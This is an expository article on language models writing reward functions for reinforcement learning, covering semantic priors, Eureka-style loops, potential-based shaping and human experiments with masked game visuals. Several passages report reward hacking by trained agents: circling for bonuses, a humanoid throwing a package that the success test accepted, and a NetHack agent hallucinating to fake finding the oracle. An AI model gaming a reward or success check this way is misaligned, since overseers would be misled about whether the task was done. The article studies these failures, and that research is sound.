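# When semantic priors mislead automated reward design in unfamiliar environments

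## How a language model designs a reward, and what it infers from appearances

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that rates what just happened, and over many attempts learns to act in ways that earn higher numbers. The person or model that writes the rule for producing those numbers is the reward designer. Engineers used to write these rules by hand, which took a lot of adjustment, but since about 2023 researchers have also used language models. A designer has to know what counts as success in the task, and the description it receives often leaves part of that out. A language model tends to fill the gap by inferring from what things are called and how they look.

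### A key, a locked door and a green square

DoorKey is a small puzzle from MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds. A wall with a locked door divides a room in two. A key lies on one side and a green goal square on the other. The puzzle's documentation page, Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, lists seven actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens the door) and done. Drop and done have no use in this puzzle.

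The agent is the program that moves about the room. The state is the whole situation at one moment (where the agent stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key, whether the door is open). The agent sees only a seven-by-seven patch of squares. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action based on what it sees, and training means changing the policy. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time.

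The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number for each step. In DoorKey's own reward function, the step that reaches the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), and every other step earns 0. An agent that reaches the goal in half the allowed steps therefore gets 0.55. This reward is called sparse because the agent receives it only on completing the task. It describes the task exactly but gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from, since an agent acting at random has to fetch the key, open the door and walk to the green square before it gets any reward. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on this reward alone for 3,000 episodes in an 8×8 room. By the end, the agents reached the goal 2.3% of the time.

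The usual remedy is shaping, which adds reward for intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write shaping rewards. In one run, its first attempt added one-time rewards of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, plus 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. Its program detected these events by searching a line of text for phrases such as "opened door".

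Haiku had never interacted with that room. It had a written description and general knowledge of what keys are for. A semantic prior is an expectation drawn from a thing's look or name before any interaction with it. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins et al., 2023) gives the standard examples from video games, where new players already know that keys open doors, that ladders are for climbing and that a snake may be an enemy. In this setup, the reward designer has a semantic prior but the learning agent does not. MiniGrid represents a key to the agent as 5 and a door as 4, and an untrained network would presumably learn about as well if the two numbers were swapped.

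In the standard version of DoorKey, the designer hardly needs that prior to identify the goal, because every episode comes with the sentence "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". Without this sentence, the designer has to do goal inference, which means working out which states count as success when nobody has fully specified them. It would probably still get DoorKey right, because one of the squares is called "goal".

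### Eureka's loop

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for having a language model write reward functions, and *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, still treats it as the canonical example. In *Eureka*, the designer is given a task description *l*, an environment *M*, a learning algorithm *A* that turns a reward function *R* into a trained policy, and a fitness function *F* that scores the policy. The designer must find the *R* that maximises *F*(*A*(*R*)). A reward function is therefore judged only by the behaviour it produces, not by how well its code reads.

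The search runs in rounds:

1. The model (GPT-4, in the original) receives the task description, for example "To open the cabinet door", and code from the environment. A script first cuts the code down to the parts that expose the state and action variables.
2. The model writes 16 reward programs independently. Some crash, but with 16 tries at least one ran in every environment.
3. Each working program trains an agent of its own.
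4. *F* scores the agents. For the cabinet, *F* is 1 if the door has moved past a fixed position and 0 otherwise.
5. The best program goes back to the model with a summary of how *F* and each component of the reward changed during training. The model also gets some advice, such as to rewrite everything if success rates stay near zero. It then writes 16 new programs.

Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search and repeated the search five times in each environment, for a total of 400 reward programs per task. When they reduced the summary in the last step to only the values of *F*, the average score on one of their two benchmarks fell by 28.6%.

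In 2023, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who had built the tasks on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. People usually quote the 24 cases as an 83% win rate, although they include matches. Others have since changed the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) explores reward functions as a tree. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) added a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. It scores each subtask from videos of the trained agent and revises the reward code accordingly. The original loop is now used mostly as a baseline. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), for example, reran a cut-down version with GPT-6 Astra for comparison.

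### Three ways to supply the reward, and where a prior gets in

A language model can design a reward by writing it as code. Eureka does this, and so does *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which was developed at about the same time. In *Text2Reward*, the model takes an instruction such as "push the chair to the marked position" and a compact, commented summary of the environment in the style of Python classes. On 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks, the resulting rewards trained agents about as well as expert-written ones did, or better.

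A code-writing model uses words like `fingertip_pos` to select which quantities matter, without access to a view of the environment. Ma and colleagues remark that picking the relevant variables is mostly a matter of common sense, which means it relies on semantic priors. Their trimming script increases this reliance by withholding the simulator's internals, so the model has to infer what a door does when pushed from the word "door".

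A model can also judge observations directly, without writing any code. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, did this for NetHack, an old and very difficult dungeon game that prints a short message on 10 to 20% of its screens. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, read pairs of messages and picked the more promising one of each pair. A small network *r* then learned to reproduce the choices, on the assumption that the model prefers observation *a* to observation *b* with probability

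e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*)),

and its output, after some filtering, became the reward. "The door opens." ranked among the messages it valued most. Llama 2 never saw the map or the list of actions, so the prior came in through the wording of the messages.

Klissarov and colleagues also tried a prompt without any hints about what good play looks like. The agent still did well, and they conclude that the model can infer goals by itself. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because their preliminary checks had shown that Llama 2 already had knowledge of NetHack, and recalling what a famous game is about is much easier than working it out.

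In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) distinguished writing reward code from producing reward values. Writing code requires access to the environment's source or a detailed description of its variables, and it works poorly with images and free text. A model that judges observations needs captions. In their simplest variant, the model labels each message "helpful" or "unhelpful" while the agent trains, and the system stores the labels in a lookup table, so the bonus depends only on the message's exact wording. Changing "The door opens." to "The beast wakes." might therefore flip the label even if nothing in the dungeon had changed. If a vision-language model did the labelling, changing how the image looked could have the same effect.

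The remaining way is to have the model propose subgoals. Du and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. A language model receives a caption of what the agent can see and a list of verbs, then suggests what to do next. The agent earns a reward whenever a caption of what it has just done is close enough in meaning to one of the suggestions, as measured by the cosine similarity between their vector representations. Names therefore matter both when the model generates a suggestion such as "pick up the key" and when the software compares that phrase with the caption. Of the suggestions, 64.9% were sensible, suited to the situation and achievable. About 5% were impossible under the game's rules, such as building a house.

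### The wrong goal, the wrong beliefs, the wrong code

If an agent trained on a reward designed by a language model stands by the door forever, holding the key, at least three different mistakes could be the cause.

The designer may have had the wrong goal. Perhaps it mistook the key for treasure and rewarded the agent for holding it. Vague instructions make this mistake more likely. Xie and colleagues asked for a reward that would make a simulated four-legged robot lie down, without specifying which way up, and the robot ended upside down. After a user watched the video and gave one sentence of feedback, the model wrote a new reward that corrected the problem.

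The designer may instead have had the right goal but wrong beliefs about how the environment works. In that case, the goal was for the agent to reach the green square, but the designer rewarded carrying the key to the door in a room where a different object opens it. The suggestion to build a house in Crafter is the same kind of error, because the goal is reasonable but the game has no houses.

The designer may also have understood everything and written bad code. For example, Haiku's reward of 0.01 for each step with the key lets an agent collect reward by delaying. Another error is to read MiniGrid's action 0 as a compass direction when it means "turn left". Wang and colleagues class this as "semantic/API misunderstanding", but it makes more sense to count the errors in that category as coding errors than as misjudgments of what keys are for. Their examples are misread action numbers and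 calls to undocumented fields, and none appeared in the accepted programs once the prompt spelled out the interface.

The distinction matters because each kind of error needs a different repair. Running the program exposes much of the bad code. Xie and colleagues fed error messages back to the model and cut the rate of faulty programs from 10% to near zero. Error messages won't reveal that the door opens some other way; finding that out takes experience of the room. Even plenty of experience won't correct a wrong goal unless some of it bears on what the goal is. Semantic priors can produce wrong goals and wrong beliefs, but they have little to do with coding mistakes such as a misplaced 0.01.

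### Why the success signal has to be independent

A success signal, such as Eureka's *F*, measures real task completion without depending on the reward designer's guess. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) uses a very simple one for DoorKey, a single function that checks whether the agent and the goal are in the same place.

In the earlier example, the designer mistakes the key for treasure and gives a reward of 1 for picking it up. The agent learns this quickly, and its reward climbs to the maximum and levels off. If the designer also has a success signal, it sees a success rate of about zero and has reason to reconsider its guess. Wang and colleagues automate this comparison with a rough rule that raises a warning when the average reward exceeds 0.5 while fewer than 20% of episodes succeed. Without a success signal, the designer sees only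 the reward curve, which looks the same as it would if the guess had been right. Further rounds of revision will then make the agent even better at picking up keys.

Two tasks in Eureka's own list accidentally have names that conflict with their descriptions. DoorCloseInward is described as opening a closed door, and DoorOpenInward as closing an open one. GPT-4 received both the name and the description of each task, but the wording alone doesn't show which is correct. The fitness function can settle this because it gives credit for only one outcome.

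At least in an experiment on priors, the designer also must not see the signal. *RDA* (Lee et al., 2026, preprint) includes the prompt for its Eureka baseline, and the environment code in that prompt contains the success condition. A model that can read this condition does not need to infer the goal, whatever the objects are called.

Ma and colleagues concede that the success signal *F* may not match what people want, and that many open-ended tasks have no such signal. Lee and colleagues told a simulated humanoid to walk up to a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target. Trained with Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead, and the success test accepted the throw.

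*Motif* describes a strange failure in a NetHack task that asks the agent to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. The software declares success when a nearby character *appears* to be the oracle. The agent learned to kill and eat a particular mould that made it hallucinate, then wait until a passing monster looked like the oracle. A success signal based on appearances can therefore be wrong in the same ways as a reward designer that relies on them.

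### The same room, altered

Eureka, *Text2Reward* and Wang and colleagues' experiments all concern reward design itself, but the names in their environments are nearly always accurate, so they show how far a model gets when its priors are good. Testing what happens when the priors are useless or wrong requires altering the environment, which experimenters do in three standard ways.

A masked version keeps the rules and makes the pictures or names uninformative. A reversed version also keeps the rules, but its pictures or names suggest the wrong role. A changed-rules world keeps the familiar pictures and names and alters what things do. In DoorKey they could look like this:

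| Version | What the designer sees or reads | What the objects do | The guess "fetch the key, open the door" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A key, a door, a goal | The key unlocks the door; the goal square ends the episode | Natural and correct |
| Masked | Three plain tiles, or `object_1`, `object_2` and `object_3` | As in the original | Correct, but nothing suggests it |
| Reversed | A skull in place of the key, an enemy in place of the door | As in the original | Correct, but appearances speak against it |
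| Changed rules | A key, a door, a goal | The door opens at a push; the key does nothing | Natural and wrong |

MiniGrid suits this because an experimenter can rename any of its objects, redraw it, or give it a different effect. *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives* (2019) lists the objects as wall, floor, lava, door, key, ball, box and goal, each with a name and a colour, and notes that a key opens a door of the same colour. Success is checked the same way in all four rooms, by whether the agent stands on the goal square, so one signal can score every version.

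Masking is hard to do thoroughly because the same information can reach the model in several ways. The mission sentence names the key, the door and the goal and gives the order of events, so it has to be removed or changed along with the pictures. When Wang and colleagues removed the line of event text from DoorKey, success fell by only 2.2 percentage points, within the noise, because the model could still follow progress through a variable that records what the agent is carrying.

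Memorisation may also have affected the results, as Wang and colleagues could not determine whether their models had been trained on MiniGrid's descriptions or code. A model that recognises DoorKey may simply recall a suitable reward. Masking the room would prevent that recognition as well as remove the meaning of the names, so either change could explain a drop in performance from the original to the masked version. The comparison between masked and reversed versions is cleaner because both disguise the room, but only the reversed one pushes the designer towards a particular mistake.

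## When prior knowledge should help and when it should harm

Probability theory gives a rough idea of how much harm such a push should do. Suppose the designer has a list of candidate goals and gives each one a starting probability based on how plausible it looks. These probabilities are its prior. After each test, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of that result if the candidate were the true goal, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Language models don't explicitly keep such a list, so the calculations below describe an ideal reasoner. A real model with the same prior will probably do no better.

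### Five objects, one goal

A room holds five objects, one of which is the goal. Touching an object shows at once whether it is the goal, and touching the goal completes the task. The best plan is to try the objects from most to least plausible. *Guessing under source uncertainty* notes that this order minimises the expected number of guesses when the probabilities are right.

In the original room, the designer's prior ranks the goal first, so finding it takes 1 test. In the masked room, all five objects look equally plausible, so the goal is equally likely to turn up at any point in the order, and finding it takes an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 5 = 3 tests. In the reversed room, the prior ranks the goal last, so finding it takes 5 tests. Masking adds two tests and reversal adds four, so reversal should do more harm than masking. One way to check this prediction is to time people on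 altered versions of a game.

A less extreme prior can have the same effect. Suppose the most plausible object is the goal in 50% of ordinary rooms, the next in 20%, and the rest in 15%, 10% and 5%. Finding the goal then takes an average of 2 tests in ordinary rooms, 3 in masked ones and 4 in reversed ones. The masked average is always halfway between the other two, because reversing the order moves the object in place *k* to place 6 − *k*. *Mismatched Guesswork* (2019) treats this exact reversal as a special case.

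Partial reversals are less clear-cut. *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Mismatched Guesswork* (2023) proves that the extra guessing caused by a wrong order is equivalent to a variant of the Kendall tau distance, which in its basic form counts the pairs that two orderings rank differently. Of the ten pairs that five objects form, a full reversal gets all ten wrong, a random order gets five wrong on average, and an order that swaps two neighbours gets one wrong. A room whose pictures mislead about only two objects could therefore take fewer guesses than a fully masked one. The prediction holds for reversals that push the true goal well down the list.

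In this example, reversal always takes less than twice as many tests as masking, however many objects there are, because *n* is less than double (*n* + 1) ÷ 2. This limit holds because a single test permanently rules out a wrong guess, which real tests seldom do.

### How long a wrong guess survives

Suppose there are six objects, and one is a decoy that looks very much like a goal. The designer gives the decoy a 0.9 probability of being the goal and gives each of the other five, including the true goal, 0.02. The odds are 45 to 1 in favour of the decoy over the true goal.

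Suppose also that a visit to a true goal would fail to register with probability 0.1. Each fruitless visit to the decoy then multiplies the odds by 0.1, the probability of that result if the decoy were the goal. One visit brings the odds down to 4.5 to 1 and a second to 0.45 to 1. If the chance of failing to register is 0.5, say because the agent may need a key first and carries it on only half its visits, each fruitless visit only halves the odds. They are still 1.4 to 1 after five visits and drop below 1 on the sixth. Once the odds are below 1, the designer no longer prefers the decoy, but it still has five equally plausible objects to work through.

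This arithmetic assumes that visits fail independently. If the agent never picks up the key, every later visit repeats the first and adds no information, so the odds stay at 22.5 to 1.

Something similar happened in the search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Searchers listened for the beacons on the flight recorders, apparently passed over the crash site and heard nothing. The crash had probably damaged the beacons, so listening again would not have helped. Stone and colleagues (2014) describe in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* how they drew one probability map that allowed for working beacons and another that assumed the beacons had failed. The wreck lay in a high-probability area of the second map. They concede that estimating the wreck's position and the chance of beacon failure jointly would have been better.

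If a prior gives a hypothesis zero probability, no evidence can raise it, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area because someone had already searched it. A language model that writes sixteen reward programs, all for the same decoy, behaves for that round as if its prior on everything else were zero, whatever confidence it might report.

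Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how the regret of Thompson sampling depends on the prior. The method picks a candidate at random according to its current probability, acts as if that candidate were true, and updates on the outcome. Regret is the reward lost over *T* steps compared with always taking the best action. With two actions and two candidates, worst-case regret grows as √(*T*/*p*) when the true candidate's prior probability *p* is small, and as √((1 − *p*)*T*) when *p* is close to 1. Cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.02 therefore raises worst-case regret roughly fivefold, well past the ceiling of two in the five-object room, and smaller values raise it further. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) warns that the standard guarantees for this method assume priors that favour nothing in particular, which is the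 masked case.

### When the guess becomes a reward

Systems that play games with unstated goals can test a guess about the goal by acting on it. A reward designer usually has to turn its guess into a reward first, and an agent then maximises that reward for a whole training run.

Suppose the designer believes in the decoy and adds a plain bonus of 1 every time the agent enters its square. Reinforcement learning normally counts later rewards for less, multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, an agent standing next to the decoy can step in and out forever and collect

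1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3.

A true reward of 1 received on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39. The best policy under this reward is to keep stepping in and out of the decoy and never go to the goal. This doesn't depend much on the decoy being close, since the loop would still be worth about 2.0 if the agent first entered the decoy on the tenth step too.

Such loops occur in practice. In a 1998 experiment quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

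Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, for how promising it seems. A step from *s* to *s*′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

If the decoy has a potential of 1 and every other state has 0, stepping in earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping out earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which one step of delay discounts to −0.9, so the round trip nets zero. Standing on the decoy loses 0.1 a step. Bahrpeyma (2026) adds in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps in a loop can still earn a positive reward, as stepping in does here, but no policy can raise its discounted total by looping.

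The same cancellation works along any route. Adding up the discounted extra rewards from *s*₀ to *s*_T gives

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does next, and the last term shrinks towards zero as the route gets longer, if the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the optimal policy stays optimal however badly Φ is chosen. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of shaping reward can guarantee this.

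Language models don't normally write rewards in this form. Wang and colleagues state that their rewards carry no such guarantee, and they distinguish one-time bonuses from bonuses that repeat at every step. A one-time bonus for touching the decoy can send the agent on a detour, but afterwards only the goal still offers a reward. A repeated bonus gives the agent an incentive to keep collecting it instead of finishing the task.

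Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose asking the model for a potential instead of a reward. The model scores from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing its current subgoal, and the software applies the formula to those scores. They argue that errors in the scores then cannot change the optimal policy, a protection that *Eureka* and *Text2Reward* lack. They checked this on a three-state example, where even potentials up to 20 times as large as the task's own reward did not change the best policy.

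Hounwanou and colleagues' argument has a gap, though. The cancellation requires the potential at the end of one step to equal the potential at the start of the next. Their formula scores both ends of a step against the same subgoal, so when the subgoal changes, part of the score doesn't cancel and acts as a bonus for finishing the old subgoal, even if that subgoal was a mistake. Bahrpeyma gives a formula that works for potentials that change during training. It uses the new potential for the state the agent arrives in. Hounwanou and colleagues also switched the shaping off in their DoorKey trial because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware, so the trial did not test whether a model's potentials speed up learning.

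### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee preserves the optimum of an existing task reward. If the designer has to guess the goal and its guess is the only reward, there is no correct optimum to preserve.

Potential-based shaping can also fail where episodes end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first yields 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Setting the potential to zero at the last state of every episode fixes this. A designer that relies on appearances could easily miss this step, since it would tend to give the highest potential to the state it identifies as the goal.

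Even with correct endings, the theorem covers only which policy is best. Whether the agent ever finds that policy is a separate matter. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied learners that keep a table of Q-values, their running estimates of the future reward for each action in each state. Adding potential-based shaping has the same effect on such a learner's behaviour as adding Φ to its starting estimates. A potential is thus a prior in an almost literal sense. (Bahrpeyma cautions against extending the equivalence to neural networks without qualification.)

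Wiewiora cites results that a learner whose starting estimates are too low may need time exponential in the size of the problem to reach the goal even once, whereas optimistic estimates keep the time polynomial when actions have predictable effects. This suggests that a goal drawn as a skull may be worse than a decoy drawn as treasure. An agent that overrates the decoy will go there and find less reward than it expected, but one that underrates the goal may stay away and never correct its estimate.

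Even a good potential doesn't ensure quick learning. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true value of each state as the potential, which should be the best possible guidance. On a 25×25 grid, learners whose Q-values started at 0 converged quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

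Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured several of these effects in MiniGrid, with hand-written rewards. In one task the agent crosses a small room through the only gap in a line of lava. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal and another the shortest walkable route. The straight-line version has the right goal but a wrong belief about the environment, because it ignores the lava. A third reward paid a plain bonus for getting closer in a straight line and charged nothing for moving away. With ten training runs each and the usual seven-by-seven view, the results were:

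| Reward used in training | Final success | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-route potential | 93% | 28.9% |
| Plain bonus for getting closer | 0% | 7.7% |

The straight-line potential did not detectably speed up learning, and it more than doubled early deaths. Part of the reason is that these potentials are negative away from the goal but must be zero at every ending, including death in lava. Halfway along the route, a step into lava therefore earns 0.5, while the best step forward earns only about 0.12. Dying gains the agent nothing over a whole episode, but an untrained agent responds to single rewards before it has learned the value of whole episodes. With the plain bonus, agents went round in loops and failed in all 20 runs across two tasks.

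The shortest-route potential sometimes failed too. In the other task, which has a wall instead of lava, 3 of 10 agents with a narrower view never learned with it, although all 10 learned from the task reward alone. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not establish the cause. A designer that treats a failed training run as evidence against its guess needs to allow for correct guesses that fail. If a correct guess fails three times in ten, it takes four failed runs to overturn the 45-to-1 prior.

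*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the average update of policy-gradient methods unchanged and can make the updates noisier. This is in some tension with Khabibullaev and Dandekar's result, in which a good potential clearly helped a policy-gradient method. The difference may arise because their method also learns an estimate of future reward, which starts out wrong, and shaping changes what that estimate has to learn.

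### Treating a written reward as evidence

An agent could also decline to take the designer's reward at face value. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about the reward the designer had in mind. They represent a reward as a set of weights on features such as "grass" or "target". If the true weights are *w*\*, the probability that the designer writes *w̃* is proportional to

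exp(β × the average true reward of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in the training environment).

The number β represents the designer's competence. At β = 0 the designer writes a reward at random, and at a high β it nearly always writes one that works. Applying Bayes' rule to this model gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

In the test world Lavaland, the designer writes a reward with only grass, dirt and a target in mind, and the training maps contain nothing else. The agent then moves to a map with lava. Since any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, the written reward carries no information about lava, and the agent remains uncertain about it. The agent plans for the worst of the reward functions it still considers possible, so it goes around the lava. An agent that follows the written reward literally may walk through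 it.

A second test is closer to the case of misleading appearances. Two sensors give matching readings of the terrain in training, but on the new map one sensor reads some squares as grass while the other reads them as the target. The cautious agent heads for a target that both sensors identify. Inverse reward design could therefore help when a designer wrote a reward for an ordinary room and the agent later enters a reversed one. But as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, the agent also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. This could be a problem in a reversed room, where the goal itself may be unfamiliar.

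A designer that starts out in the reversed room is a harder case because the method makes two assumptions about the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the first, that the designer knows the true reward at least implicitly. The second is that the reward it writes works reasonably well in the training environment. A language model that has to guess the goal from pictures may meet neither condition. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, the decoy and the true goal are equally likely beforehand, and β = 3. A written reward for the decoy is then e³ ≈ 20 times as likely if the decoy is the goal as if it isn't, so a reward written for the decoy by mistake becomes strong evidence that the decoy is the goal.

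Collecting more rewards from the same designer makes this worse. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that a designer wrote separately for several environments, and assumes they are independent given the true reward. That assumption is reasonable for a person who knows the task and makes occasional mistakes. But if the same misleading picture appears in five environments and the designer writes a reward for the decoy each time, combining the five rewards gives odds of over three million to one in favor of the decoy.

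Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic errors of this kind to future work. A small change to the model shows how much these errors matter. Suppose there is an even chance that the designer rewards whatever looks most like a goal, in every environment. The odds in favour of the decoy are then below 2 to 1 after one reward for it, and remain so even after five.

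## Experiments that hide or reverse what people expect from a game

In the five-object room, an ideal reasoner took longer to find the goal when the pictures meant nothing, and longer still when they were misleading. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) timed people under the same three conditions in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. Their subjects played a game and did not design rewards, so the results bear on reward design only indirectly. They concern goal inference and exploration, which a reward designer also has to manage. The same is true of the psychologists' experiments with toys, machines and crafting games described below.

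### One game, many sets of pictures

Dubey and colleagues first had forty people play a simple platform game in which a robot climbs ladders and avoids fire and angry pink creatures to reach a princess. The players finished in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 key inputs. Another forty people played the same game with meaningless textures in place of the pictures and needed about 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs. A learning agent with no knowledge of the world needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

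The main experiment used a larger game modelled on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known among reinforcement learning researchers for its difficulty. The player crosses platforms and climbs ladders to fetch a key and take it to a door, avoiding a pink enemy and spikes. The only reward is 1, for reaching the door with the key, which also ends the game. Touching the enemy, jumping on a spike or falling off the bottom resets the game.

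For each version, Dubey and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and nobody played more than one version. They told players to finish as quickly as possible with the arrow keys but did not say what finishing involved. They paid $1 for completing the game and allowed 30 minutes. The layout, the reward and the shortest route stayed the same, while the pictures changed as follows:

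| Version | What changed | Minutes | Deaths | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Masked meanings | Objects and ladders became plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Reversed meanings | Dangers looked pleasant; the key and door looked dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Hidden objects | Decoy blocks covered the platforms, so the real objects no longer stood out | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
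| Masked affordances | Textures like those of platforms and ladders filled the empty space | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| No visual similarity | Empty space filled as above, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Everything masked | All of these cues hidden at once | about 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

An affordance is an action that an object or surface allows a person to take, such as standing on it or climbing it. The last column counts the distinct game states a player passed through, a rough measure of how much the player explored.

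The reversed version showed the enemy as a coin, the spikes as ice creams, the ladders as fire, the key as spikes and the door as an enemy. Players took longer on it than on the version with masked meanings, as the arithmetic predicts. That difference was statistically significant at the 5% level, and the differences between the original and each of the other versions were significant at the 1% level.

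Reversed pictures hurt people's performance more than meaningless ones, but by a smaller margin than the simple model of the five-object room suggests. In that model, masking did exactly half as much harm as reversal. In the real game, masking added 2.5 minutes and reversal added 4.3, so masking did 58% as much harm measured by time. It did 66% as much measured by states visited and 75% as much measured by deaths.

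One likely reason is that players can correct some mistakes quickly. Someone who jumps on an ice cream and dies has learned about every ice cream in the game. The opposite mistake, avoiding a key drawn as a spike, is harder to correct, as it was for Wiewiora's learners whose starting estimates were too low. The averages combine both mistakes, so they can't show which slowed players more.

### What pictures and names give away

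Dubey and colleagues suspected that the game's pictures help players mainly by revealing where the reward is. If so, people who can recognise a key and a door should go to the key first. Nearly all players did so in the original game, but only 42 of 120 reached the key before the door when the pictures' meanings were masked.

Most of the other 78 must have touched the door while it was still useless to them. This is the fruitless visit from the earlier arithmetic, except that the player is visiting the true goal. A player who then rules out the door has to reconsider it later. When meanings were masked, players took longer to get from the key to the door, even as a share of their total playing time, so the delay wasn't just due to slower play overall.

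The layout of the level partly determines which block a wandering player reaches first, and the position records, unlike records of people thinking aloud, can't show what players believed. The figure of 42 out of 120 is therefore not a reliable measure of how many people guessed the goal correctly. Dubey and colleagues made this comparison only for the original, masked-meaning and hidden-object versions. The reversed version would have been more informative because it would have shown whether people actively avoided the key.

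People can also use meanings to judge which intermediate steps are worth taking. In Little Alchemy 2, an online game, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements two at a time, such as fire and earth to make lava. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs make anything, and players get no reward beyond the new elements. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed the records of 29,493 players. People favoured combinations likely to produce an element with many further uses, a preference the researchers call empowerment. For example, life and clay make a human, which leads to 83 other elements, while life and space make an alien, which leads only to a UFO.

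To see whether this preference depended on meaning, Brändle and colleagues built two smaller games with identical recipes. Tiny Alchemy kept the names and pictures, while Tiny Pixels, a masked version in the sense used here, had scrambled pictures and nonsense names such as "Vode" and "Snay". The 97 people who played Tiny Alchemy made 466 attempts on average and ended with 89 elements, compared with 159 attempts and 28 elements for the 98 who played Tiny Pixels.

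Players' preference for useful elements disappeared in Tiny Pixels, where its weight in a statistical model of their choices fell from 0.30 to −0.05. A weaker tendency to try elements they had seldom used had a weight of 0.09 in both games. Without meaningful names, people seem to have fallen back on this tendency.

The gap between 89 elements and 28 exaggerates the difference in success per attempt. Dividing elements by attempts gives about 19 per 100 attempts with meaningful names and 17 without. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people who stop early see only the start of the game, where discoveries may be easier. Still, much of the gap arose because players of Tiny Pixels gave up sooner, even though both groups earned money for new elements.

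The names in Little Alchemy were also bound to help, since the game's creator chose recipes that make sense. Brändle and colleagues argue that this doesn't undermine their conclusions, because people share the intuitions behind the recipes. That is a fair defence of the finding about exploration, but they did not test a version that reverses those intuitions, for example by having fire and earth make snow, so the effect of such a reversal remains an open question.

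The result is relevant to reward shaping because a designer that knows the goal must still decide which intermediate steps to reward, and it can often infer them from names. In a masked version of a crafting game, a designer told that the goal is to make a human would not know that clay is useful.

### Why general expectations outrank specific ones

Dubey and colleagues ranked the expectations by how much worse players did without them. The most important was that things that stand out are worth investigating, followed by the expectation that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what objects mean and knowing which surfaces can be walked on or climbed came next, with no significant difference between the two.

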